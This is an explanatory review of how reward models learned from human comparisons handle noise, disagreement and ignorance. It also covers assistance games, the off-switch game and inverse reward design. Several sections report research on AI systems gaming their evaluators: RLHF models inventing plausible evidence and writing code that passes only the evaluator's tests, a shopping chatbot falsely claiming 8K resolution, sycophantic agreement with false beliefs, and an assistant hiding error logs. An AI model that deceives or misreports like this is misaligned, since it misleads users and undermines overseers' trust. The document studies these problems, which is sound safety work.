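| Accuracy | Mistakes fluency for accuracy |
| Fluency | Makes no mistakes |
| Nothing | Picks fluent answers out of habit |
| Clumsiness | Always picks what they value least |

With enough detail filled in, each description would predict every label the annotator will ever give, including repeats.

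The last two seem contrived, but a preference for simpler explanations does not rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation. A program that already reproduces someone's behaviour needs only a little more code to specify that the person values nothing, or values doing exactly what they do. Reversing both the values and the planner adds little more than two minus signs, so "wants accuracy and pursues it imperfectly" is about as simple as "hates accuracy and is imperfectly bad at avoiding it".

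They also argue, though only as a conjecture, that the explanation most people would find reasonable is more complex than these, because it must specify which choices are errors and how strong each bias is. The conjecture could be wrong, since human behaviour comes from brains that may contain something like aims and plans, and the shortest program for the behaviour might model those too. Even then, the same explanation with everything reversed would be nearly as short.

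But people routinely infer each other's values and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what counts as a reasonable goal or an error, which observation alone can't supply. These assumptions may be simple. *Normative assumptions need not be complex* describes a short program that searches an artificial agent's code for a part that scores outcomes and a part that acts on the scores. The program could extract values far more complex than itself, but it would find nothing in a human brain.

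In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested modest assumptions on simulated agents that moved around a grid with biases such as overconfidence. They assumed that an agent plans the same way in similar tasks. The reversed explanation still fits under that assumption, so they added either that the agent is close to optimal or that its goals are known in some tasks. Learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones. But the neural network that learned them was an inaccurate planner, and the resulting errors outweighed the benefit of learning.

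Tasks with known goals can also be used with comparison labels. Suppose a developer has questions with known answers and assumes that annotators want the correct one. On these questions, annotators choose a fluent wrong answer over a clumsy right one 90% of the time, and a fluent right answer over a clumsy wrong one 98% of the time. If correctness and fluency each add a fixed amount to the margin, correctness adds 0.85 points and fluency adds 3.04.

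If 80% of people prefer the more fluent answer to a question that nobody can check, the margin is 1.39. Subtracting 3.04 for fluency leaves about −1.7, so only 16% would prefer that answer on its other merits. The correction assumes that fluency misleads people equally on both kinds of question and that none of the 3.04 points reflects a genuine liking for good prose.

*Human irrationality* (2021) shows that, with a correct model of people's biases, their mistakes can provide extra information about what they want. It also shows that treating people as rational can be worse than not learning from their behaviour at all.

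### Training on approval

If annotators make systematic mistakes, a language model trained to please them may learn to exploit those mistakes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two tasks with known answers. In one, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

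For the questions, they used either a reward model trained on people's judgments of such arguments or one trained on general chatbot preferences. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests. They then gave 35 recruits three minutes to judge each argument, with the passage available, and gave ten students ten minutes to judge each program, which the students could run.

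| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose, but correctness barely changed. With general preferences, correctness fell by 1.8 points, according to the figures that *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reproduces. The approval rates for wrong outputs cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the increase. Carelessness can't explain it either, since evaluators spent at least as long on the model's outputs after training as before. After training, the model invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less when defending wrong answers.

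These results became a standard example of how RLHF can go wrong, but the training had serious flaws. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the reward models for the questions never received the passage. The language model received only the beginning, which in 86 to 88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer. It could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct.

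Chandna and colleagues reran the version with general preferences, using a newer language model that reasoned before answering, and gave both models the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they withheld the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the lost accuracy, while the original fall in accuracy with rising reward also depended on the older model or its prompt.

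They did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming model. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of that result. In a reply published in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues defend withholding the passage from the reward model, arguing that real annotators don't have time to check long documents. If that is right, their experiment is good evidence about annotators only when they lack the relevant information.

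Later studies support the same conclusion under different conditions. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise shoppers on products whose features only the chatbot could see. A larger language model played the shopper and rated the advice before finding out whether the product was suitable. As training went on, satisfaction rose while the true benefit to the shopper fell below zero, which is worse than buying nothing. In one example, the trained chatbot claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the shopper needed, when none of the available televisions did.

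Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, examine one systematic error, a preference for answers that agree with a user's false belief. They prove that when the Bradley-Terry model fits people's choices, a reward model trained on unlimited labels scores agreement above correction, on average, exactly when the average log-odds of people choosing agreement over correction is positive. Agreement can win most comparisons without meeting this condition. Suppose an agreeing answer beats each of nine corrections 60% of the time but beats a tenth only 1% of the time. It wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds is about −0.09, so the reward model scores correction higher on average.

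Training then amplifies the bias. If a language model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time and every agreeing answer scores one point higher than every correction, moderate optimisation can raise that rate to 40%, and optimisation three times as strong can raise it to 83%. Penalising disagreement within the ensemble would not prevent this if all members had learned the same one-point gap.

To see how common such gaps are, Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggested or insisted on something false, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest. The experiment does not show what caused the gaps, which might reflect annotators'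 bias, as in the proof, or the reward models' inability to identify the correct answers.

### Annotators who see only part of what happened

Annotators who reason well can also reward the wrong behaviour because they see too little of it. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied information that annotators have and the reward model lacks. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies the opposite case, in which the evaluator doesn't see everything the AI system did. The evaluator forms a belief about what probably happened and chooses between two runs based on their expected value under that belief.

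In their main example, an AI assistant installs software and can hide error messages from the evaluator, who sees only a log. Suppose a visible failure is worth −5, a hidden failure −6, and not trying 0. If the log contains no message, the evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the assistant didn't try, so the run seems to be worth −0.6. The hidden failure therefore looks 4.4 points better than the visible one, although it is one point worse. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 99% of labels would favour hiding the error. Most labels in this comparison would favour hiding it unless the evaluator thought the chance of a hidden failure was above 83%.

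Lang and colleagues prove a general result for cases where the same events always produce the same view. It follows from an identity for averages over an assistant's runs:

apparent value = true value + overestimate − underestimate

Suppose training on labels produces behaviour that looks better than the best possible behaviour but is worse. Then either the overestimate of its value has grown or the underestimate has shrunk. They call the first "deceptive inflation", and hiding errors is an example. They call the second "overjustification", where the assistant gives up some real value to make its good work visible. Their example is a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work, which informs the adviser well but leaves no time to plan the next steps.

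A developer who knew exactly what evaluators believed could correct some of these mistakes, but even unlimited labels might not determine the true values. If a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, the labels determine only the average value of the two cases. If evaluators think both are equally likely and the average is 5, the true values could be 6 and 4, or −90 and 100. In four small simulations, ordinary training never found the best behaviour. Training that took the evaluator's beliefs into account found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck.

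Real evaluators' beliefs are much harder to specify. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), which develops this approach, accepts that modeling them precisely is unrealistic. The problem is likely to grow as AI agents take on longer tasks, because evaluators may not have time to follow everything an agent did. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) is motivated by this difficulty.

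### Ways to expose the errors

A developer can give some annotators information that others lack and compare the two groups' labels. In the medicine example, an ensemble trained on ordinary labels would predict a 0.9 preference for the wrong answer, and one trained on pharmacists' labels would predict nearly 0. Each ensemble could have a narrow spread, but the gap between their averages would reveal the mistake.

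*Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a careful version of informed labelling. Annotators saw a reference answer, put correctness before length and fluency, and could report a tie or say that they couldn't judge. This requires someone to know the right answer. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) notes that annotators may lack the expertise for some mathematics and coding questions. Lang and colleagues' evaluators would need access to everything the assistant did. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing a few expensive labels based on full information with many cheap ones, or letting evaluators question the AI system, but nobody knows how to guarantee that the system will answer honestly.

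Annotators must also use the information they have. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checking AI-suggested labels let more errors through when they had to correct each error they reported. Extra pay for the best performers made no meaningful difference.

Researchers can measure annotators' mistakes directly on tasks with checkable answers. If annotators got 90 of 100 such questions wrong, the standard error of that rate would be three percentage points. But people may make different mistakes on questions that nobody can check, such as how to comfort a friend. A check can also be too weak to catch mistakes. One of Wen and colleagues' trained models wrote a program that passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed the evaluator's first test.

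Some mistakes appear only after people act on an answer. Liang and colleagues therefore showed the simulated shopper what would happen after the purchase before asking for a rating. With this change, satisfaction and true benefit rose together, and a study with human participants also favoured the new chatbot. The simulated outcomes need not be perfectly accurate, provided the chatbot's advice can't influence them. But if the simulator leaves out a side effect, the evaluator still won't see it. Real outcomes avoid this problem but may take years to appear, and a bad result can follow good advice by chance.

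When no later outcome will show whether a label was right, developers can ask annotators to reconsider after reading arguments or evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky in which some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after reading an argument for the other side. But a changed answer isn't necessarily better. In Wu's experiment, many people defended an answer they had just rejected, so their explanations are weak evidence of what they wanted. And Ghafouri and colleagues point out that people may form a preference only when asked for it.

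A fairer test would give randomly chosen annotators the best case for one answer and the others the best case for the other. If 70% of the people who chose the fluent answer switch after reading about the drug interaction, and only 5% of those who chose the clumsy one switch after reading the opposing case, choosing the fluent answer was probably a mistake. If both groups switch equally often, the arguments changed the labels, but we can't tell which answer people would endorse with better information.

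## Which source, if any, is uncertainty about what people value

In the medicine example, nine in ten annotators firmly prefer the fluent answer, but all of them would choose the clumsy one if they knew about the drug interaction. So a question about which answer people value could be about any of these:

- one person's settled preference, which is the choice that person would usually make
- many people's preferences, either as a distribution or combined into an aggregate such as the majority's choice
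- what people would endorse after reflection, with the relevant facts and time to think

A developer can know the first two exactly and still be wrong about the third. Which of the three the developer is trying to learn therefore determines whether noise, disagreement or model ignorance counts as uncertainty about values.

### Ignorance about labels

A reward model predicts labels, so its ignorance is about values only to the extent that labels reflect values.

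In case C, there is hardly any doubt about what someone who asks for a sock pattern wants. A knitting manual could supply the missing information without recording anyone's preferences. Suppose instead that a user asks for a funeral speech, no training label concerned speeches, and the two answers being compared are a solemn one and a gently funny one. An ensemble's predictions might be just as scattered as for the sock pattern, but here the uncertainty is about what the family would want. The distinction isn't perfectly sharp. A book on local funeral customs would help a little, though only because customs are evidence of what people want.

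The spread can also be narrow when a lot of uncertainty about values remains. Let V be the answer people would endorse after reflection, and let L be the share of labels each answer would win if labels were unlimited. Then

H(V) = I(V; L) + H(V | L)

The first term on the right is how much you would expect to learn about V by finding out L. The second is the uncertainty about V that would remain. More labels of the same kind can reduce only the first term, because they reveal only L. An ensemble's spread is at best a guide to uncertainty about L.

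In the medicine example, L is already known, so the first term is zero. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 30% chance that people would reverse their verdict if better informed. The second term is then 0.88 bits, out of a possible 1. Every member of the ensemble still predicts 0.9, so the spread is zero.

### A known split and an unknown user

Disagreement in a population does not have to involve any uncertainty. Suppose 70% of people firmly want detailed answers, 30% firmly want brief ones, and a developer has established this with many repeat labels. The 70/30 split is then a fact about what people value.

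An assistant that meets one of these people still doesn't know which kind of user it is facing, but it can ask. Suppose the reply is correct 90% of the time for both kinds of user. If the user asks for detail, Bayes' rule gives

P(wants detail | asks for detail) = (0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1) = 0.63 / 0.66 ≈ 0.95

A request for brevity raises the probability that the user wants brevity from 30% to 79%. One question reduces the assistant's uncertainty from 0.88 bits to 0.43 on average, but it doesn't change how divided the population is.

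The same split is therefore aleatoric for a reward model that sees only the prompt and the answers, and epistemic for an assistant that can talk to the user. This fits the definition that Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, proposed for engineering risk analysis. They call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory (another word for aleatoric) if not.

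Adding an input can remove aleatoric uncertainty, as in the earlier example of a missing variable, but Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that it also tends to increase epistemic uncertainty, because a richer model needs more data. If a developer adds the user's identity to the reward model's input, the label variance of 0.21 disappears for users with firm tastes. But the model then has to learn each user's taste separately, and it has no labels from a new user.

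Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen warn that epistemic uncertainty can make random events depend on each other, and that a modeller who treats it as chance may overlook this dependence. Suppose an assistant always writes detailed answers and a user makes ten requests. If each request independently had a 30% chance of needing a brief answer, the assistant would choose the wrong style three times on average, and the chance of ten wrong choices would be about six in a million. If the user instead always wants the same style, and there is a 30% chance that it is brief, the average is still three, but the chance that all ten are wrong is 30%.

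Asking about a user's taste helps only if tastes persist, and we can't tell from anonymous labels whether they do. A 70/30 split in such labels could also come from users who each want detail 70% of the time, in which case there are no different kinds of user to identify. Saravanan and colleagues also do not treat all persistent disagreement as meaningful pluralism.

Eliminating disagreement doesn't always teach us about values, either. *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (2023) argues that the source of uncertainty is a separate question from whether it can be reduced. For example, if annotation guidelines affect how much annotators vary, then variation in the data can be reduced, though many researchers would call it irreducible. That is correct, but a guideline that told annotators always to prefer the shorter answer would make the labels unanimous even though 70% of people would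 still want detail.

The split also has to be estimated. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* makes this point about wind loads on buildings. The wind is random, but engineers estimate its statistics from past records, so their description of the randomness is uncertain too. Similarly, if a developer finds that 70 of 100 randomly chosen users want detail, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points. A larger sample would reduce this uncertainty about the population's values.

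### Why a person's answer changes

Within-person noise is harder to classify because it has several possible causes. Suppose someone shows a chatbot a bad poem they wrote and asks whether it's good. An annotator compares two answers, one frank and one comforting, and picks the frank one on Monday but the comforting one on Thursday.

If the annotator is indifferent, a model that predicts 0.5 has learned all there is to know about their preference. If the annotator has a preference but answered carelessly, repeating the question would reveal it. When each answer independently has a 20% chance of being wrong, the majority of five answers is right 94% of the time.

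An annotator may also be torn between honesty and kindness. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) use the term "preferential gap" for a choice in which a person neither prefers one option nor finds the two equally good. Their example is someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They propose modelling decisions in three steps, in which people evaluate the options by each of their values, weigh those values against each other where they can, and then decide. A torn annotator can judge how honest and how kind each response is, but has trouble weighing honesty against kindness.

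A developer could try to tell these causes apart by asking annotators to rate honesty and kindness separately, more than once. Another test, from philosophy, is to improve one option slightly. If the two options were equally good, the improved one should now be better, but if they were hard to compare, the improvement might not settle the choice.

| Cause | Separate ratings, repeated | Effect of fixing an awkward phrase in one answer |
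|---|---|---|
| Indifference | steady, with neither answer better overall | that answer usually wins |
| Carelessness | erratic | little, if the annotator is barely reading |
| Inner conflict | steady, with each answer better on one value | little |

A developer may know that a torn annotator values both honesty and kindness without knowing how the annotator trades one off against the other, and the annotator may not have a settled trade-off at all. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues, as its title suggests, that safe AI systems have to allow for incomplete preferences as well as uncertainty.

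An ordinary reward model can't represent a preferential gap, because it gives every pair of answers a definite margin, and a margin of zero means they are equally good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention one alternative, a reward with several components, such as honesty and kindness. An ensemble could be built the same way, with each member scoring one component. Its members would then disagree permanently about the poem, but their disagreement would not be uncertainty of any kind.

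### The sources compared with the meanings

This table gives the result for each combination.

| Is it uncertainty about... | one person's settled preference? | many people's preferences? | what people would endorse after reflection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-person noise | Partly. It can hide a preference until there are enough repeats, but an indifferent or torn person may have none. | Only slightly. Slips blur the split, but many repeats can correct for them. | Possibly. A torn person might reach a settled view by thinking longer. |
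| Persistent disagreement | Yes, when the assistant doesn't know which kind of user it faces. | No. Once measured, the split is a fact about values, though the choice of aggregate remains open. | Unclear. Better information might end the disagreement or leave it as it is. |
| Model ignorance | Yes, if the missing labels would reflect the person's taste. No, if the gap is factual. | Yes, with the same exception. The model may not know how people would split. | In part. Filling the gap with labels leaves open whether people would stand by them. |

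The blurring in the first row can be noticeable. If 70% of people prefer detail and everyone mistakenly picks the option they don't prefer 10% of the time, detail gets only 66% of the labels.

Overall, model ignorance comes closest to being uncertainty about what people value, but only where labels are good evidence of those values. Several theories of how AI systems should handle values are more specific about the kind of uncertainty required.

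### Assistance games and the off-switch

Assistance games make uncertainty about a person's values part of the AI system's task. In the original version, from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The robot starts with a probability for each possible function and learns from what the person does.

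*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a small game of this kind to work out when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot is considering an action worth U to the person. It can act immediately, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and let the person decide. A rational person allows the action only if U is positive.

Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.7 to U being 10 and 0.3 to U being −20. Acting immediately is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average. Waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average, because the person would stop the action if U were −20. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the off-switch alone.

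The argument holds only if the robot is uncertain about U and the person's decision depends on U. If the person allowed the action half the time regardless of U, waiting would be worth only 0.5, and the robot would do better to act. If the robot already knew that U was positive, waiting would gain nothing, and it would be worse than acting if the person might press the switch by mistake. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off-switch.

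They also consider a person who sometimes makes mistakes, mostly when little is at stake. The chance that this person allows the action is the logistic function of U/β, where a larger β means more mistakes. This is the Bradley-Terry model with a margin of U/β. With β = 10, the person allows the good action 73% of the time and the bad one 12% of the time, so waiting is worth about 4.4.

Within-person noise therefore weakens the case for the robot to defer to the person. Persistent disagreement between people can strengthen it, if the robot is uncertain which side this person is on. Gaps in the robot's information can also strengthen it, even when the missing information is factual. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot that had the person's exact utility function could still choose a disastrous action if it lacked a fact that the person had. For this argument, it hardly matters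 whether the robot is uncertain about facts or values, as long as the person knows better.

An ensemble could support this reasoning if each member were a complete hypothesis about one person's reward function, and the number of members for each hypothesis were proportional to its probability. In the 70/30 population, seven of ten members would represent a preference for detail and three a preference for brevity. If a user asked for detail, Bayes' rule would multiply the weight of the seven by 0.9 and the weight of the three by 0.1, giving 6.3 and 0.3. The preference for detail would then have 95% of the total weight, as calculated above.

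An ordinary ensemble trained on anonymous labels can't learn from the user's reply in this way. With enough labels, every member predicts a 0.7 probability that a person prefers detail. Since the reply is equally likely under every member, their weights don't change. Young describes the same failure in the hidden switch example. Half the members of a faithful ensemble would predict one position and half the other, but a hedged average has a lower training loss, so every member learns that instead. The ensemble that *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* trains to match votes is closer to what an assistance game needs, but its rankings needn't belong to any real person.

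*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) represents uncertainty about what a user wants with a language model instead of a reward model trained on comparisons. The language model proposes several descriptions of what the user might want and scores how well each fits the conversation so far. The system then simulates how the user might reply to a question, and asks it only if the expected benefit outweighs the downside of asking. In household planning tasks, the system satisfied 56 to 59% of preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. A language model played the user in these tasks, so the results don't show how well the descriptions capture what real people want.

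Most assistance games also assume that the person's reward function stays the same. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets it change from round to round. In that setting, a person who gives a different answer the second time may have a new preference, which the repeat-label method would count as noise.

Critics object that uncertainty gives a robot a reason to defer only while the robot remains uncertain. Suppose its belief about U is a normal distribution with a mean of 1. Waiting for a rational person to decide is worth 0.40 more than acting if the standard deviation is 2, but only 0.004 more if it is 0.5. Losing this incentive is harmless if the robot has learned the right values. But if it started with wrong assumptions about how people choose, it may become confident in the wrong reward function and stop deferring when it should still defer. The same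 problem arises when an ensemble unanimously prefers the wrong medical answer.

### Inverse reward design

Another approach treats the reward function as evidence. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The engineer tests the robot only on dirt and grass, and never thinks about lava. The stated reward doesn't penalise lava, so a robot that optimises that reward may drive straight through lava.

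Their robot instead asks which true reward functions might have led the engineer to write this one. It assumes that engineers tend to choose rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment:

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × expected true reward in training)

Here β is larger for more skilful engineers. Since the training environment had no lava, a true reward that ignores lava and one that punishes it fit the stated reward equally well, so seeing the stated reward doesn't change the robot's beliefs about lava. If it initially believed there was a 20% chance that lava carries a 100-point penalty, it still believes that, and a shortcut through lava that saves 5 points isn't worth the risk. In simulations, a robot that combined this reasoning with cautious planning avoided lava even when the engineer had given it no lava detector.

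To apply this to comparison labels, a developer would keep an ensemble of every plausible reward function that could have produced the labels on the training prompts. Suppose no training answer has more than 300 words and longer answers usually win. "Longer is better" and "longer is better up to 300 words" then fit the data equally well, so the ensemble should contain both. Ordinary training does not ensure this. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, ensemble members extrapolated in the same direction even when their pretraining differed.

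In inverse reward design, the robot can consider only the reward functions that its designers thought to include. The method also relies on the stated reward being good in the training environment. If annotators are misled on the training prompts themselves, as in the medicine example, the method would treat their mistakes as evidence of what they want.

### Choosing how to combine people

All of this concerns one person's reward function. With several people, even perfect knowledge of everyone's preferences doesn't determine which answer is best. Suppose two groups of users score three answers as follows.

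| | 55% of users | 45% of users | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 3 | −4 | −0.15 |
| Answer B | 0 | 3 | 1.35 |
| Answer C | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

Answer A is the majority's favourite, B has the highest average, and C is best for whoever comes off worst. All the facts about these users are known, so anyone still unsure which answer people value is unsure how to combine their preferences.

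More comparison labels can't settle which rule to use for combining people's preferences. People could vote on the rule, but someone would have to choose how to count those votes. A developer could instead assign each rule a probability and combine the rules' results. But one rule counts votes and another averages scores, so combining their results would require a common scale, and choosing that scale is another decision about how much weight to give each person.

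The scores may not be comparable between people. In the Bradley-Terry model, a large margin means a person chooses consistently, not necessarily that they care a lot. Someone who always picks the shorter answer but would hardly mind the longer one has a larger margin than someone who cares deeply but finds the choice hard. Economists have long argued over whether utility measures welfare in a way that can be compared between people or only represents each person's own ranking.

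An ensemble could leave the choice of rule open only if it kept each group's scores separate and on a common scale. Ordinary training on anonymous labels uses one rule, the Borda count, to combine the groups before anyone calculates a spread. If these users always choose the answer they score higher, the Borda count puts A first and B last. Every member of the ensemble follows this rule, so the spread doesn't reflect any other. A developer could train each member to follow a different rule, but the spread would then reflect the developer's indecision about which rule to use, and more data would not reduce it.

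### Preferences that people construct when asked

So far we have assumed that each person already has a preference, which the labels reveal. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, describes a different view that emerged from two decades of research on decisions, which is that people often construct their preferences when asked for them. The best-known evidence comes from choices between gambles. Many people choose a gamble with a likely small prize over one with an unlikely large prize, but put a higher price on the second. If they had a fixed ranking, choosing and pricing should both reveal it. Slovic asks in what sense preferences exist if the ranking depends on the method.

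Simon (2008) reports experiments in which people's preferences changed while they were making a decision. The changes had faded after a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. This supports the idea that people construct preferences for the decision at hand, and suggests a label may record a preference that lasts little longer than the task. But the preferences returned to a baseline, so something more stable also existed, and labels collected on several occasions might reveal it.

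If people have no underlying true preference, variation in one person's answers can't be error around it. A developer could still be uncertain about how someone would answer a particular question, but an ensemble would need the question's format as an input to represent that uncertainty. An ensemble trained only on direct comparisons lacks that input. If people favour answer A in direct comparisons but rate B higher when they see the answers separately, the ensemble's members would converge on A, with a narrow spread.

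The view also makes reflection a less secure standard. Asking people to reflect is another way of eliciting their preferences, and the order in which they hear the arguments might affect what they endorse. If it does, a person may have several answers they could endorse after reflection, with no fact about which is the real one.

### Doubts about preferences as the target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people construct preferences, but they think people do so from reasons and values that AI systems could learn about more directly. They conclude that developers should build an AI system to meet standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, instead of trying to satisfy preferences. They also think the people the system affects should negotiate those standards. For the medicine question, a standard of accurate advice would favour the clumsy answer even though 90% of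 annotators rejected it.

On this view, an ensemble's members would have to represent different interpretations of the standard. Ordinary comparison labels are poor evidence about these interpretations, because they mix judgments about whether an answer meets the standard with whatever else the annotator liked. Asking annotators which answer is more accurate would be more useful than asking which is better.

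However, noise, disagreement and model ignorance would remain. People can waver over whether an answer is honest, disagree about what a good assistant should do, or face a case unlike any they have considered. They may also fail to agree on a standard, and the developer would then have to choose one, much as developers have to choose a rule for combining preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their argument as a research agenda, not as a decisive case.

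They also suggest a way to learn what people would want if they were more thoughtful and better informed. Much apparent irrationality, they argue, comes from making sensible use of limited time and attention. A model of those limits could help separate mistakes from preferences, and it would give more weight to choices made after longer deliberation. But in the kidney experiments, people took longer on the divisive comparisons when they departed from their usual answer, so giving slow choices more weight would favour the less typical ones. People may have thought harder about those choices, or they may just have been hesitating. A developer could find out by later showing people their quick and slow choices, along with more information, and asking which they stand by.

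## Choosing a response to each source

No matter how a developer defines people's values, they eventually have to decide whether to handle an uncertain comparison by buying more labels, asking the user, or picking an answer. If the comparison is as clear-cut as case A, B or C, about forty judgments are enough to tell which case it matches.

### From test results to a verdict

Suppose an ensemble predicts about 0.5 for a comparison. The developer shows the comparison to twenty people who can judge it (knitters, for the sock pattern), then asks the same people again a few weeks later with the sides re-randomised.

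| | First round | Second round | Verdict | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: nearly identical answers | about 10 for each | about 10 repeat their choice | within-person noise or a hidden tie | more labels per pair, or accept a tie |
| Case B: long or short answer | about 10 for each | all 20 repeat | persistent disagreement | ask the user, personalise, or state an aggregation rule |
| Case C: sock pattern | all 20 for the sound pattern | all 20 repeat | model ignorance | labels on such inputs, or caution until they arrive |

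If people were evenly split, the chance of all twenty choosing the same answer would be about two in a million. If everyone wavered, the chance of all twenty repeating their first answer would be about one in a million. Real comparisons usually mix the sources, so testing a pool of similar comparisons is more practical. The medicine example would never reach this test, because the ensemble confidently predicts 0.9 for the wrong answer.

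For noise, the value of more labels depends on how strongly people favor one answer. If the true share for one answer is 80%, five labels are usually enough. At 55%, the majority needs about 270 labels to be right 95% of the time. The only gain is an answer that people choose 55% of the time instead of 50%, so it is better to leave the margin near zero and let the language model give either answer.

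If most annotators abstain when they have the option, the comparison is a hidden tie. An abstain button then saves money and keeps habits, such as picking the longer answer, from affecting the labels.

When people persistently disagree, an assistant can ask users what they prefer, but only if they are there to answer. An assistant that writes one help page for thousands of readers has to settle on a length, and the developer should say whether that choice follows the majority, the average score or the worst-off group. When the uncertainty comes from the model's ignorance, the assistant might respond cautiously. For example, it could recommend a published sock pattern, or warn that nobody has tested the one it is offering.

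### The wrong remedy

Each remedy can fail badly when a developer applies it to another case.

| | More labels per pair, or a tie | Asking or personalising | Labels on unfamiliar inputs, or caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | suitable | the assistant stores a coin flip as the user's taste | experts spend time on two answers that are equally good |
| Case B | half of users keep getting the length they dislike | suitable | the assistant avoids both answers, though each is what half of its users want |
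| Case C | half of users get a pattern they can't knit | the user can't tell which pattern works either | suitable |

Treating labelling errors as differences in taste does the most damage when people share a preference. Suppose everyone prefers the same answer but picks the other one 20% of the time by mistake. An assistant that personalises from one label per user will give 20% of users the wrong answer, while one that pools the labels will give everyone the right one.

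Treating differences in taste as noise favors the majority at everyone else's expense. If 52% of users firmly want long answers, more labels will measure that majority more precisely, but the other 48% will get longer answers than they want every time.

Mistakes about case A mostly waste money, but mistakes about cases B and C lead to bad answers for users. A developer who can afford only one check should probably collect labels from people who know the subject, because one round of these labels is enough to reveal case C.

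### Mean minus a multiple of the spread

Often there is no time for any of this, because a language model is already in training and needs a score for every answer it produces. A common solution is to penalise disagreement within the ensemble:

penalised score = mean − k × spread

The spread is the standard deviation of the members' scores, and k sets how cautious the rule is. Suppose we have corrected for the members' constant offsets, and two answers to the same prompt score as follows.

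| | Mean | Spread | k = 0 | k = 0.5 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer X | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Answer Y | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Y wins without a penalty and X wins with a multiplier of 1. The order reverses at k = 0.75.

If the spread comes from ignorance, we have good reason to distrust Y's lead. Training favours answers with high scores, and an answer can score highly because it is good or because the ensemble's estimate is too high. Suppose the true quality of answers to this prompt has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the spread is the typical error of the mean score. The best estimate of an answer's quality is then its mean score divided by (1 + spread²), which is 0.96 for both X (1.0/1.04) and Y (1.3/1.36).

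Allowing for overrated answers therefore removes Y's advantage, even for a developer who doesn't mind risk. Choosing X is a sensible precaution if a bad answer would do more harm than a good one would do good. The choice should also be temporary. If new labels reduce Y's spread to 0.1 and leave its mean at 1.3, Y's penalised score becomes 1.2, which is higher than X's.

If the spread reflects disagreement, making the same subtraction means deciding whose preferences count. Suppose the members represent two equal groups of users. One group values Y at 1.9 and X at 1.2, while the other values Y at 0.7 and X at 0.8. These values produce the means and spreads in the table. With two equal groups, the mean minus one standard deviation equals the score of the less satisfied group, so a developer who sets k to 1 is choosing the response that the less satisfied group scores highest.

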